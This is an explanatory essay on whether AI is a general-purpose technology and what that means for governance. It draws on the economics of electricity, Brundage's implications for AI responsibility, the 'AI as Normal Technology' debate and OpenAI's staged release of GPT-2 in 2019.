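# How treating AI as a general-purpose technology changes its governance

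## What makes a technology general-purpose, and why governance depends on it

A general-purpose technology has many uses across the economy, room to improve, and spillovers into other inventions. Electricity, the steam engine and the computer are standard examples. Economists developed the concept in the early 1990s to help explain long-run growth. Most earlier formal growth models treated technology as a single number that multiplied an economy's output, so they could not explain why some inventions affect the whole economy and others only one trade.

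The concept later entered AI governance, a field concerned with the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. If a machine has one use, a regulator can examine it. When a system has thousands of uses, some of which nobody has thought of yet, someone has to decide whether rules should apply to the system, its developer or each use, and the developer has to judge before release what strangers will do with it. In *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) worked out the consequences of seeing AI as a general-purpose technology. He had also helped publish GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

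Most AI systems today run on a model, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer works through many examples and adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit the examples. A language model is trained on text to predict the next word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Developers can fine-tune a trained model by training it further, for a shorter time, on material for a particular purpose. People use the finished model by giving it a prompt, an instruction or question usually in ordinary language, which doesn't change the parameters. A base model is a trained model on which people build many products and uses. Generative AI refers to models that produce text, images and other material.

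### The economists' criteria

In a 1995 paper that had circulated since 1992, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave three criteria for a general-purpose technology. The technology must have general applicability, meaning many industries can use it as an input. It must show technological dynamism, meaning it keeps getting better or cheaper. And it must bring innovational complementarities, meaning industries invent more because they use it.

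Most of the theory depends on the last criterion. A better computer chip makes it worthwhile for a carmaker to design new electronics, and the carmaker's orders give the chip company a reason to improve the chip again. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes?*, describe this loop and point out that it can run in either direction. Because each side's best investment depends on what the other does, a poor early product can discourage users, weak demand can discourage the producer, and a promising technology can stall.

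Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar used a somewhat different list of criteria in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*: a fairly distinct technological core that runs through all the applications, much scope for improvement, a variety of uses, and spillover effects. They found only about two dozen technologies in history that met these criteria, among them writing, printing, electricity and the computer. Their later *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* expanded the list to six characteristics. An important addition was that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. Electricity has none, because no other source of power will run a computer or a laser. The felt-tip pen also has many uses, but an economy without it would manage with other pens.

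Bekar and colleagues also separated two meanings of "general" that are often confused. A technology may have many uses, as electricity does, or one use that nearly everybody needs. The three-masted sailing ship only moved things from one place to another, and the printing press only copied text. They count both kinds as general-purpose. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, found the resulting boundary hard to defend because it includes ships but excludes the screw, which goes into almost any mechanical device. Bekar and colleagues reply that generality is a matter of degree and that economists often divide a continuous range into classes, as when they speak of capital-intensive industries. They write that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, though the date of the change is debatable.

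That answer is reasonable for a theorist, but a regulator may have to act while a technology's status is still in doubt. Early potential is also a poor guide. Bekar and colleagues mention hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough for wide adoption. Lasers did become general-purpose by their criteria, with uses from astronomy to shop checkouts, but they fitted so well into existing industries that they caused little of the upheaval associated with electricity or steam. So regulators can't tell how much disruption to prepare for just from whether a technology is general-purpose.

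### The dispute over whether AI qualifies

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe requires only that a general-purpose technology be a valuable input to many processes and enable important complementary innovations. He thinks AI "will plausibly be the quintessential" general-purpose technology by this definition. AI's status is less certain under stricter tests. Brundage thought the requirement of a distinct technological core was the most doubtful one for AI, because the field includes methods with little in common, such as searching through trees of possible moves, sorting data into clusters, and learning by trial and reward. He noted that other researchers had made the case for deep learning alone (the training of many-layered neural networks), which is a more unified technique.

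Vannuccini and Prytkova checked AI against each criterion and concluded that it did not fit. On general applicability, they distinguished between having many uses and being widely used. Firms in almost every industry had found uses for AI, but few used it much. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, only 2.8 percent of firms were testing or using machine learning. In 2019, the information sector advertised more AI jobs than any other, but they made up just 2.4 percent of its postings. On substitutes, Vannuccini and Prytkova argued that most companies could go back to older software and carry on. They accepted that AI was improving and spurring invention elsewhere, but they attributed the improvement to joint progress in algorithms, computing hardware and data, with different customers creating demand for different parts. Makers of driverless cars, for example, want accurate algorithms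 and low-power chips, while drug companies want explainable algorithms and access to medical records.

Their alternative is the large technical system, a concept from the history of technology for networks of equipment, organizations and rules, such as railways, telecommunications and power supply. Analysts of these systems identify the "system builders" who extend the network and fit its parts together. They also look for the lagging component that holds back the rest, which might be data in one year and chips in another, and for momentum, the stage at which a system has grown so large that outside pressure hardly changes its course. For AI, this approach directs attention to the companies that control computing power, data and standards, and it gives governments a reason to act before the system becomes too hard to change. *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova,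 2024), the journal version of the paper, keeps the system view.

A technology can be both a large technical system and a general-purpose technology. Railways and electricity are standard examples of large technical systems, and Bekar and colleagues also count both as general-purpose technologies. A regulator could accept the account of AI as a system of chips, data and system builders and still have to deal with its wide range of uses.

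AI adoption is now far higher than the older survey showed, though firms still don't depend on AI as deeply as they do on electricity. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, report that about 17 percent of US firms used some form of AI in March 2026, according to a representative Census Bureau survey. McKinsey's figure for November 2025 was 88 percent, but its sample leans heavily toward large corporations. In a late 2025 Gallup survey, half of US workers said they had used AI at work, though only 13 percent used it daily. Baily and colleagues find only "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, written for the OECD, similarly conclude that it appears to meet all three of the classic criteria, although productivity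 gains may take time. Bresnahan, who helped to invent the concept, was more reserved. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), where GPT stands for general-purpose technology, he observed that early commercial applications had been narrow but extremely profitable, and that wide use across other sectors would need some new innovations.

Much of this has to be resolved before the idea is useful for governing AI's effects on growth and jobs, because those effects depend on how many firms adopt AI and how thoroughly they reorganize around it. Misuse depends instead on the range of things people can do with the system as it stands, since someone can use a model for fraud without waiting for the other 83 percent of firms to adopt AI. The literature on growth contains little about that range.

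### Breadth of application and breadth of ability

Brundage distinguishes two senses in which AI may be general. The first is breadth of application, which means the technology is useful in many parts of society, even if each system does only one thing. Image classification, for example, can be used to sort holiday photographs, inspect factory parts or look for tumors in scans, but each use may need a separately trained model. The second is breadth of ability, which means a single system can do many different tasks without modification. People have this breadth of ability, and language models increasingly do too.

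Breadth of application and breadth of ability can each occur without the other. The AI that Vannuccini and Prytkova described in 2021 had broad applications but mostly lacked broad abilities. They wrote that neural networks were tied to the task they performed, whether vision, language or games, with only rare and partial exceptions. Brundage also emphasized breadth of application, because even narrow systems were already powerful enough to matter in many fields at once. General chatbots have since made breadth of ability common, and some of his conclusions now have stronger support than he gave them.

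He treats generality as a spectrum in both senses. Programs that follow fixed rules for a single purpose are at one end. A system that could do every task efficiently would be at the other, but such a system is physically impossible, and even people are not fully general. Between these ends, a technology is more general if people can steer it toward a more diverse set of tasks, with less human work for each task they add. This definition can be used to judge which of two versions of the same system is more general. It also accounts for human work, which a list of the machine's abilities would leave out. A model that could do a thousand tasks, but only after an engineer spent a month on each, would be less general than one that needed only a sentence of instruction for each.

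### How steering a system to a new task has changed

In the mid-2010s, a hospital that wanted to sort incoming letters by urgency would typically have asked staff to label thousands of old letters and paid engineers to train a model on them. That model could only have sorted letters. If the hospital had then wanted to summarize them, it would have had to start again almost from the beginning.

In fine-tuning, a developer first trains a base model on an enormous quantity of text, without any particular customer in mind. A hospital, for example, then adapts the model with a much smaller set of its own examples. Baily and colleagues describe several variants. Transfer learning uses specialist data to adapt a model from one task to a related one. Instruction tuning teaches a model to recognize and follow instructions rather than only continue the text. Another method uses people's judgments of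 the model's answers to bring its outputs closer to what they prefer.

Once a model follows instructions, the hospital needs no new training. A clerk can write two sentences that explain what makes a letter urgent and paste in the letter. Access became easier at the same time. Before late 2022, most people who wanted to use OpenAI's models had to write a Python program or go through a developers' website. ChatGPT let them chat with a model instead, and a year later users could make their own versions for a specialist field such as law.

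An agent also takes over some of the steps. Given a broad goal, it makes a plan, uses tools such as a file system or a calendar, and adjusts when something goes wrong. Baily and colleagues mention agents that make medical appointments, follow up on treatment and submit insurance claims. They also cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which reads and edits files itself, whereas earlier assistants only suggested lines of code. The hospital clerk could now ask an agent to have the letters in order by noon and appointments made for the urgent patients. The user only has to say what they want, though somebody still has to check the result.

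### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on costs. Suppose a narrow system costs 100 units per task, because each task needs its own data and training. A general system costs 10,000 units to train once, then 1 unit per task for writing the prompt and running the model. For *n* tasks, the narrow route costs 100*n* and the general route costs 10,000 + *n*, so the general route is cheaper beyond about 101 tasks.

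| Number of tasks | Narrow systems, total cost | General system, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,001 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10,050 |
| 102 | 10,200 | 10,102 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 |

A developer with a thousand tasks will therefore build the general system, though nobody would build it for just one. But a person who wants to misuse the finished model doesn't have to pay the 10,000, because the developer has already spent it for the legitimate tasks. The misuser pays 1 for something that would have cost 100 to build separately. This depends on reusing a system costing much less than developing it, and Brundage notes that copies of an AI system do cost far less than its design and training.

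The cost of each added task also matters much more to the misuser than to the developer. If that cost is 10 units instead of 1, roughly the difference between fine-tuning a model and prompting it, the developer's break-even point rises only from about 101 tasks to about 111, while the misuser's cost is ten times higher. An improvement in steerability that barely changes the developer's budget can therefore remove most of the cost of a harmful use.

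The one unit in the example covers only what the model contributes, and a harmful project may also need materials, money, skill or access to a victim. Developers can also increase the number of units a misuser needs by adding safeguards, meaning refusals, filters and checks on users. Even so, one identifiable organization spends the 10,000 units in one place, while anyone anywhere may spend the one. That favors rules for the model and its developer, an approach the EU took when it made generality a legal category in its AI Act. But when the developer spends the 10,000 units, nobody knows what most of the tasks will be.

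### Brundage's five implications

Brundage wrote within responsible research and innovation, a mainly European school of thought that asks scientists and companies to consider the social effects of their work while they can still change it. Many of its scholars had been suspicious of claims of generality, and tended to ask for evidence when people promised that nanotechnology would transform everything. Brundage thought there was already enough evidence of AI's generality, so he asked what responsible conduct would require. He drew five implications, all of which hold even if AI has only breadth of application, though three become much stronger when a single system also has breadth of ability.

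AI will probably have large effects in many areas of life at once. Earlier general-purpose technologies raised growth and changed the distribution of income and wealth, and Brundage expected AI to do the same after a delay while businesses reorganized their work. Governance questions would arise in employment, education and leisure at the same time, and would therefore come before many different authorities. This depends on AI being widely used, and would hold whether people used many narrow systems or one broad system.

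More hopefully, people can also choose which uses of AI to push forward. If a wide range of tasks can be automated with enough technical work, a government or a charity can decide to fund better tools for mental health or farming. Brundage complained that there was no "GiveWell for AI", after the organization that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Nobody was systematically comparing possible applications that way, and he thought public investors should, particularly for uses that would never make a profit. Breadth of ability makes it cheaper to act on such a list, but the case for drawing one up does not depend on that breadth.

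No one can list all the uses of a general-purpose technology in advance. When Brundage and his colleagues gathered experts to think through malicious uses of AI, the group identified fake media as a general class of concern but did not foresee every form. Before they finished the report, pornographic videos began to appear with other people's faces inserted into them. The software behind those videos was narrow, so breadth of application is enough to produce the problem. Breadth of ability makes it worse, because a new use may require only a prompt, with no engineering project, equipment purchase or product launch for a regulator to notice.

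Brundage separates prediction, which tries to say what will happen, from anticipation, which prepares for a range of plausible futures. Not knowing the particular uses of AI rules out prediction but leaves plenty of room for anticipation, so he did not conclude that AI is ungovernable. The experts who warned of fake media did not predict face-swapped videos, but their warning covered the kind of harm those videos caused.

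It also helps to track the basic abilities that different applications share. Progress in computer vision affects surveillance, the reading of medical scans and the tagging of photographs, so a person who understands where vision is heading knows something about all three. For Brundage, this makes it important to forecast how basic abilities will develop, or at least to get experts to state the assumptions on which they disagree. Again, the argument applies to narrow systems that share a technique, but it is more pressing for a broad model. One round of training may improve such a model's ability to write poems, computer code and fraudulent emails, and a developer who tests only for the intended product will miss the other improvements.

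The fifth implication is dual use, which can mean having both beneficial and harmful uses or having both civilian and military ones. AI is dual-use in both senses. Brundage expected criminals, terrorists, armies and intelligence services to take up AI along with everyone else. Dafoe adds that the peaceful applications of general-purpose technologies are often difficult to separate from the dangerous ones, which makes arms control especially hard. A narrow system can also be dual-use, as when the same face recognition serves a photo album and a secret police force, but both users then want the same task done. A model with broad abilities can do a harmful task unrelated to anything its developer meant to sell, in which case withdrawing one product does not remove the danger.

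### Publication and coordination

Brundage drew two conclusions from these points about what responsibility in AI demands. One concerns publication norms, the shared expectations about what researchers should make public, when, and in what form. AI researchers had a strong habit of openness, and there is little reason to change it for a system with one modest use. But publishing a base model that can write poetry, prose and computer programs makes all of its uses available at once, including those its developers have not thought of. Brundage wanted developers to treat publication as a decision that needs reasons. He did not think this replaced scrutiny of particular products, and he acknowledged that biologists and computer security researchers had also been arguing about openness.

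Brundage's conclusion depends on scalability as well as generality. By scalability he means that people can copy a digital system cheaply and run it quickly almost anywhere. Electricity is also a general-purpose technology, but power stations cannot be copied this way. Because AI models can be, the form of release affects how much control a developer keeps. A developer cannot recall a model once outsiders have downloaded it, but a company that keeps the model on its own computers and sells access can later change the safeguards or shut out a user.

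He also concludes that AI developers need to coordinate. A company that withholds a model for fear of misuse achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar one the following month. This is a collective action problem, in which all developers would gain from cooperating but each has reasons to publish, such as recognition. The problem is worse when the harm falls on outsiders. If language models fill the internet with disinformation, the developers bear only a small part of the harm.

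A government's intentions are harder for other states to judge when it invests in AI than when it builds a missile factory. Computing power and AI talent can serve better hospitals, better weapons or both, and a nervous rival may assume the worst. Brundage therefore asked for ways for developers and governments to show credibly what they were doing with general abilities, and for procedures to hold them to account. He granted that the need for coordination was not new with AI, and used game theory to analyze the incentives.

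## Electricity: what an earlier general-purpose technology suggests

Electricity is a useful comparison for AI because its whole history is on record, from the first power stations to near-universal use. That history supports well one lesson that writers on AI policy draw from it, that a general-purpose technology takes decades to change an economy. Their second lesson, that governments regulated the uses of electricity and left the technology itself alone, is partly false.

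### How electricity spread

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and the first factory to drive machinery with it probably did so the next year. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors replaced. A typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which stood in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

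The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, so that one department could shut down while another worked. The last step was to put a motor on every machine and take down the shafts. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against this for all but the largest machines, because the separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor.

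In 1899, electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. Their share rose to 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. Manufacturing output per hour of work grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year afterwards, and it rose by more than 70 percent in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, also began to rise.

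The gains came late because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. Energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a factory's product. The large savings came from rearranging the factory. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space where the drive shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings. Manufacturers who had done this by 1901 often reported 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. But owners whose old shafts still worked had little reason to rebuild, and some plants kept their shafts until the 1960s.

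The economic historian Paul David linked the productivity surge of the 1920s to these single-machine motors. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, adds a mathematical reason for the delay. A cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it is more than halfway through its spread, and electric drive reached the halfway point around 1920. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, likewise attribute the surge to a new kind of factory built around electric power, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labor.

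Electricity also reached homes slowly. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, cites David's figure that only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century. By 1930 about two-thirds of homes had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did, because power companies saw little profit in long rural lines. Federal loans paid for many of those lines after 1935.

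### What governments and insurers regulated

Brian Williamson, a telecommunications consultant, gives the common view of this history in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He writes that steam, electricity and computing "were not regulated (though some applications were)", and that regulators waited to act until the dangers of particular applications became visible. He wants the same approach for AI. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap, for example, he thinks the remedy is a law that covers surveillance whether or not it uses AI.

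The early safety rules fit his account only loosely. Faulty wiring caused fires that insurers had to pay for. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago, which became Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical equipment for insurers. In 1897 insurers, engineers and other groups agreed on the first National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules that many cities and states later made law. The code applied to the wires in a wall whether they powered lights or machinery.

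The electrical code also came before wide adoption. When it appeared, very few homes had electric light, and motors drove only a few percent of factory machinery. The economic benefits took another two decades to show in the statistics, but bad wiring could already start a fire in any building that had it.

Governments also regulated the supply of electricity. Running two sets of power lines down one street is wasteful, so a power company tends to become a local monopoly and can overcharge. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions authority over the rates and service of electricity companies, and most other states soon did the same. Congress put interstate transmission and wholesale sales under a federal commission in 1935. In Britain, the Electric Lighting Act of 1882 had already made companies get official permission to lay cables under the streets, and it let local authorities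 buy the companies out after 21 years.

So there is a precedent for regulating the company that supplies a general-purpose technology, though the commissions dealt with prices and service. They did not ask power companies to prevent crimes committed with electricity, and the companies could hardly have done so, because a meter can't show whether a printing press is producing newspapers or forgeries. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers, by contrast, receives each request in words and can refuse it.

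### The argument that AI will spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest argument from this kind of history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI is a general-purpose technology and compare it to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, rather than a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They still expect it to transform the economy over decades.

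Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank conference divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. Something limits the speed of each stage. A model may pass the bar exam, for instance, without being much use to a law firm, because a lawyer's job doesn't consist of answering exam questions. Individuals then need time to learn what a product is good for. Narayanan illustrates the last stage with the electrified factory, where owners had to change the whole organization before they saw the main benefit.

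On this account, benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say this gives companies, institutions and governments many chances to shape the outcome, so these groups should concentrate on deployment and worry less about how fast the models improve. The argument doesn't assume that the models' progress will stall, so rapid progress since 2025 doesn't refute it, though rapid change in how organizations work would.

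### What the adoption figures show

AI has reached people quickly, as Gallup's survey of American workers showed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the economic effect depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

The figures they cite on those points are much lower. Narayanan's slides report that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people get about a quarter more done in the hours when they use it. In 2024, 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent in 2023. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through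 a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day.

The last example is weaker than it looks because use of thinking models rose sharply in 2025 once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, without users having to learn anything new. Some barriers to adoption are product flaws that the maker can fix in one update, unlike habits and institutions, which change slowly.

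The share of work hours spent using generative AI is probably the closest match to Devine's measure of factory power, though the two measures differ greatly. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery 16 years after factories first used them. Generative AI reached a roughly similar share of work hours within about three years of ChatGPT's release. So AI's early spread looks faster than electricity's, even by a measure that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. The economic gains could still take a long time to arrive. David observed that a general-purpose technology may spread fastest at the start, when its effect on productivity is still small.

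David also warned against using the past to predict a timetable. He thought the path of computers would depend on business decisions and public policy that nobody had made yet, and that close numerical matches with electricity might be coincidence. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

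In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they were wrong to attribute the widespread sense that AI is arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias. Expensive computers and slow early connections gave people years to get used to the internet, but with AI, everyone gets access to a new ability at once and has to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. They also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves recursively, with each version building a better one.

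The wider economy still looked fairly ordinary in the first half of 2026. In May, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discussed Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He noted that growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and even occupations that had seemed vulnerable were adding jobs. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's effects on work but disagreed with them about its dangers.

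### Resilience or restriction

Thompson argued that AI's abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this could justify the government stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society can prepare. It never depended on slow diffusion, they say, because "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

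"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over nonproliferation, which means keeping a technology in few hands. Nonproliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent scarce ingredient. Its basic techniques are public, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If a technical advance then made models much cheaper to train, these restrictions would fail all at once, and society would not have built other defenses.

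Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that resilience can work comes from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did, so the tools ended up strengthening security. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the steps after someone gets information from a model. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders.

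Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already defined this approach more precisely in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They describe a sequence in which a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and release decisions act on the first two steps. They define adaptation as reducing the damage while taking those two steps as given, and they divide it into avoidance, defense and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train people to recognize such emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defense), or plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen material is less useful (remedy).

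Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on models to weaken mainly because training is getting cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that, and 29 organizations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 by 2024. Rules that apply above a fixed level of ability would thus cover smaller and smaller developers, and eventually perhaps private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues still want adaptation to complement controls on models. They recommend staged release, in which a developer makes a system available step by step, because it gives everyone else time to adapt. They also doubt that society will always adapt fast enough, and point out that it took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking.

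### Where AI differs from electricity

Unlike electricity, an open-weight model can spread within hours. This may not matter much for economic growth, since firms still have to reorganize, but it matters a great deal for misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organizations to change, as defenders usually do. To protect its network, a hospital has to find the money, choose a product, train its staff and replace old equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic change because of delays like these. If they are right, the slowest organizations will be exposed for years. They accept part of this, writing that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk and recalling that in the early days of internet worms, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

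Electricity also does harm in only a few ways, mainly by shock and fire, so one code could deal with most of the danger in any building. A model with broad abilities might help with fraud, hacking and biology, and each of those needs its own defense. Training office staff to spot fake emails won't stop a dangerous DNA order. Defenders also have to know which abilities a model has, and Thompson worries that sometimes even the developer doesn't know. Delaying the model's release holds back every harmful use, but it holds back the good ones too. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that downstream defenses such as DNA screening have a different advantage, because they also stop a skilled biologist who never used AI.

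A few companies make the strongest AI models, so regulators have a small number of firms to supervise, as they do in the electricity industry. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The utility commissions are mostly ordinary by this test, because legislatures created them to regulate the suppliers' own prices and service. Audits and disclosure rules for AI developers could be ordinary too, and Kapoor and Narayanan support such requirements.

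Kapoor and Narayanan's real disagreement with Thompson is over blocking a release, where AI developers are less like utilities. A household refused by its power company had no other supplier, but someone refused by a leading AI company may find similar abilities in an open-weight model a few months later. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that good testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare. But a few months is a short time for a hospital or a town government to improve its defenses. Factory owners, for comparison, took about forty years to make good use of the electric motor.

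## GPT-2 in 2019: looking for misuse before publishing

If hospitals and town governments need years to prepare for a new kind of attack, it helps to know early what the attack will be. AI researchers made two early attempts to anticipate such harm. In 2017 a group of experts considered the whole field of AI, and in 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 while OpenAI and others tested what people might do with the model.

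### The expert workshop

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveys how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. It covers only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or seemed plausible within five years. The survey grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, which Brundage chaired with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

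Brundage classes the workshop as expert elicitation, a method for drawing out what specialists know but have not written down. The organizers first asked experts informally which topic most needed a meeting, then circulated a list of possible misuses for comment. On the first day, about three dozen people heard talks on subjects such as terrorists' use of drones and automated cybercrime, and split into groups to decide which risks were worth worrying about. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible. The authors then sent drafts to the participants and dozens of other specialists, and published the final version a year after the workshop.

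They expected AI to produce convincing videos of politicians saying appalling things and to write fake news stories automatically. They also saw that easily made forgeries would help guilty people deny genuine recordings. The workshop missed face-swapped pornography and its later use as "revenge porn". Such pornography spread on Reddit in late 2017, early enough for the authors to add a paragraph on it.

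The guest list may explain the gap. The organizers invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counterterrorism and law enforcement, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People with those backgrounds tend to think of propaganda before sexual humiliation, and the published report deals with fake media under "political security". When OpenAI was deciding about GPT-2, it also consulted specialists in online abuse, disinformation and bias.

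Brundage and colleagues also suggested that researchers in sensitive areas assess the risks before they publish, and that developers explore ways to let outsiders use a system without getting a copy. AI researchers who read the drafts were more skeptical of such proposals affecting openness than of the warnings about misuse. Brundage saw no direct effect on how the field published until GPT-2 appeared a year later.

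### Why a text predictor learned other tasks

The full version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, found by following links that Reddit users had rated well.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explain how training a model only to predict the next word can lead to breadth of ability. A language model gives a probability to a whole text *x* by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces in order:

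p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each *s* is a word or part of a word, and each factor is the probability of that piece given everything before it. A system for one task, such as translation, has to learn only p(output | input). A general system has to learn p(output | input, task), because the same English sentence might need a translation or a summary. Engineers often built the task into the system's design, but a task can also be stated in words. An instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French version form one continuous text, so a model that predicts text well enough will supply the French.

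The web is full of texts that demonstrate tasks, and nobody had to label them. Radford and colleagues found many passages in GPT-2's training data in which a writer quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English. A model that knows some French will predict the end of such a passage better, so the training favors learning French. The same reasoning applies to any task that people demonstrate in writing.

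GPT-2 answered questions about a passage as well as or better than three out of four earlier systems, without using the task's more than 127,000 training examples, but its translations and summaries were far below the best of the time. Larger versions did better. In guessing the last word of a passage, the smallest version was right 46 percent of the time and the largest 63 percent, against a previous record of 59 percent. Harmless behavior in a small version was therefore weak evidence that a larger one would be harmless.

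The same ability could serve both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then have it write reviews to match a chosen star rating. A shop could use this to draft sample text, but a dishonest seller could also use it to write a thousand fake reviews praising a bad product.

### The staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, but published only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse, or produce spam and phishing messages, and said there might be other uses it could not yet anticipate. It described withholding the model as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

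In May OpenAI formally adopted staged release, a plan to publish larger versions one at a time and study what happened after each.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large collection of GPT-2's outputs, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
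| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The dates come from OpenAI's announcements, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) puts the final release on November 5. OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected the figures.

Before each release, OpenAI had to judge whether the next version would add much danger. In May, for example, it considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human editing the text needed, how soon others might publish something similar, and the demand for good uses. It decided that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the first, but that many groups could already train one like it.

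OpenAI gave selected researchers early access to the larger versions. A team at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text. The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism looked at what extremists could do with the model. A University of Oregon team studied bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognize GPT-2's writing after the model was fine-tuned. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe this work, and what they thought other developers should learn from it, in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

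### What the tests found

In one Cornell experiment, 72 percent of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure measures what GPT-2 and an editor could do together. This is probably more useful for understanding disinformation than a measure of GPT-2 alone, but the figure overstates what the model could do without an editor.

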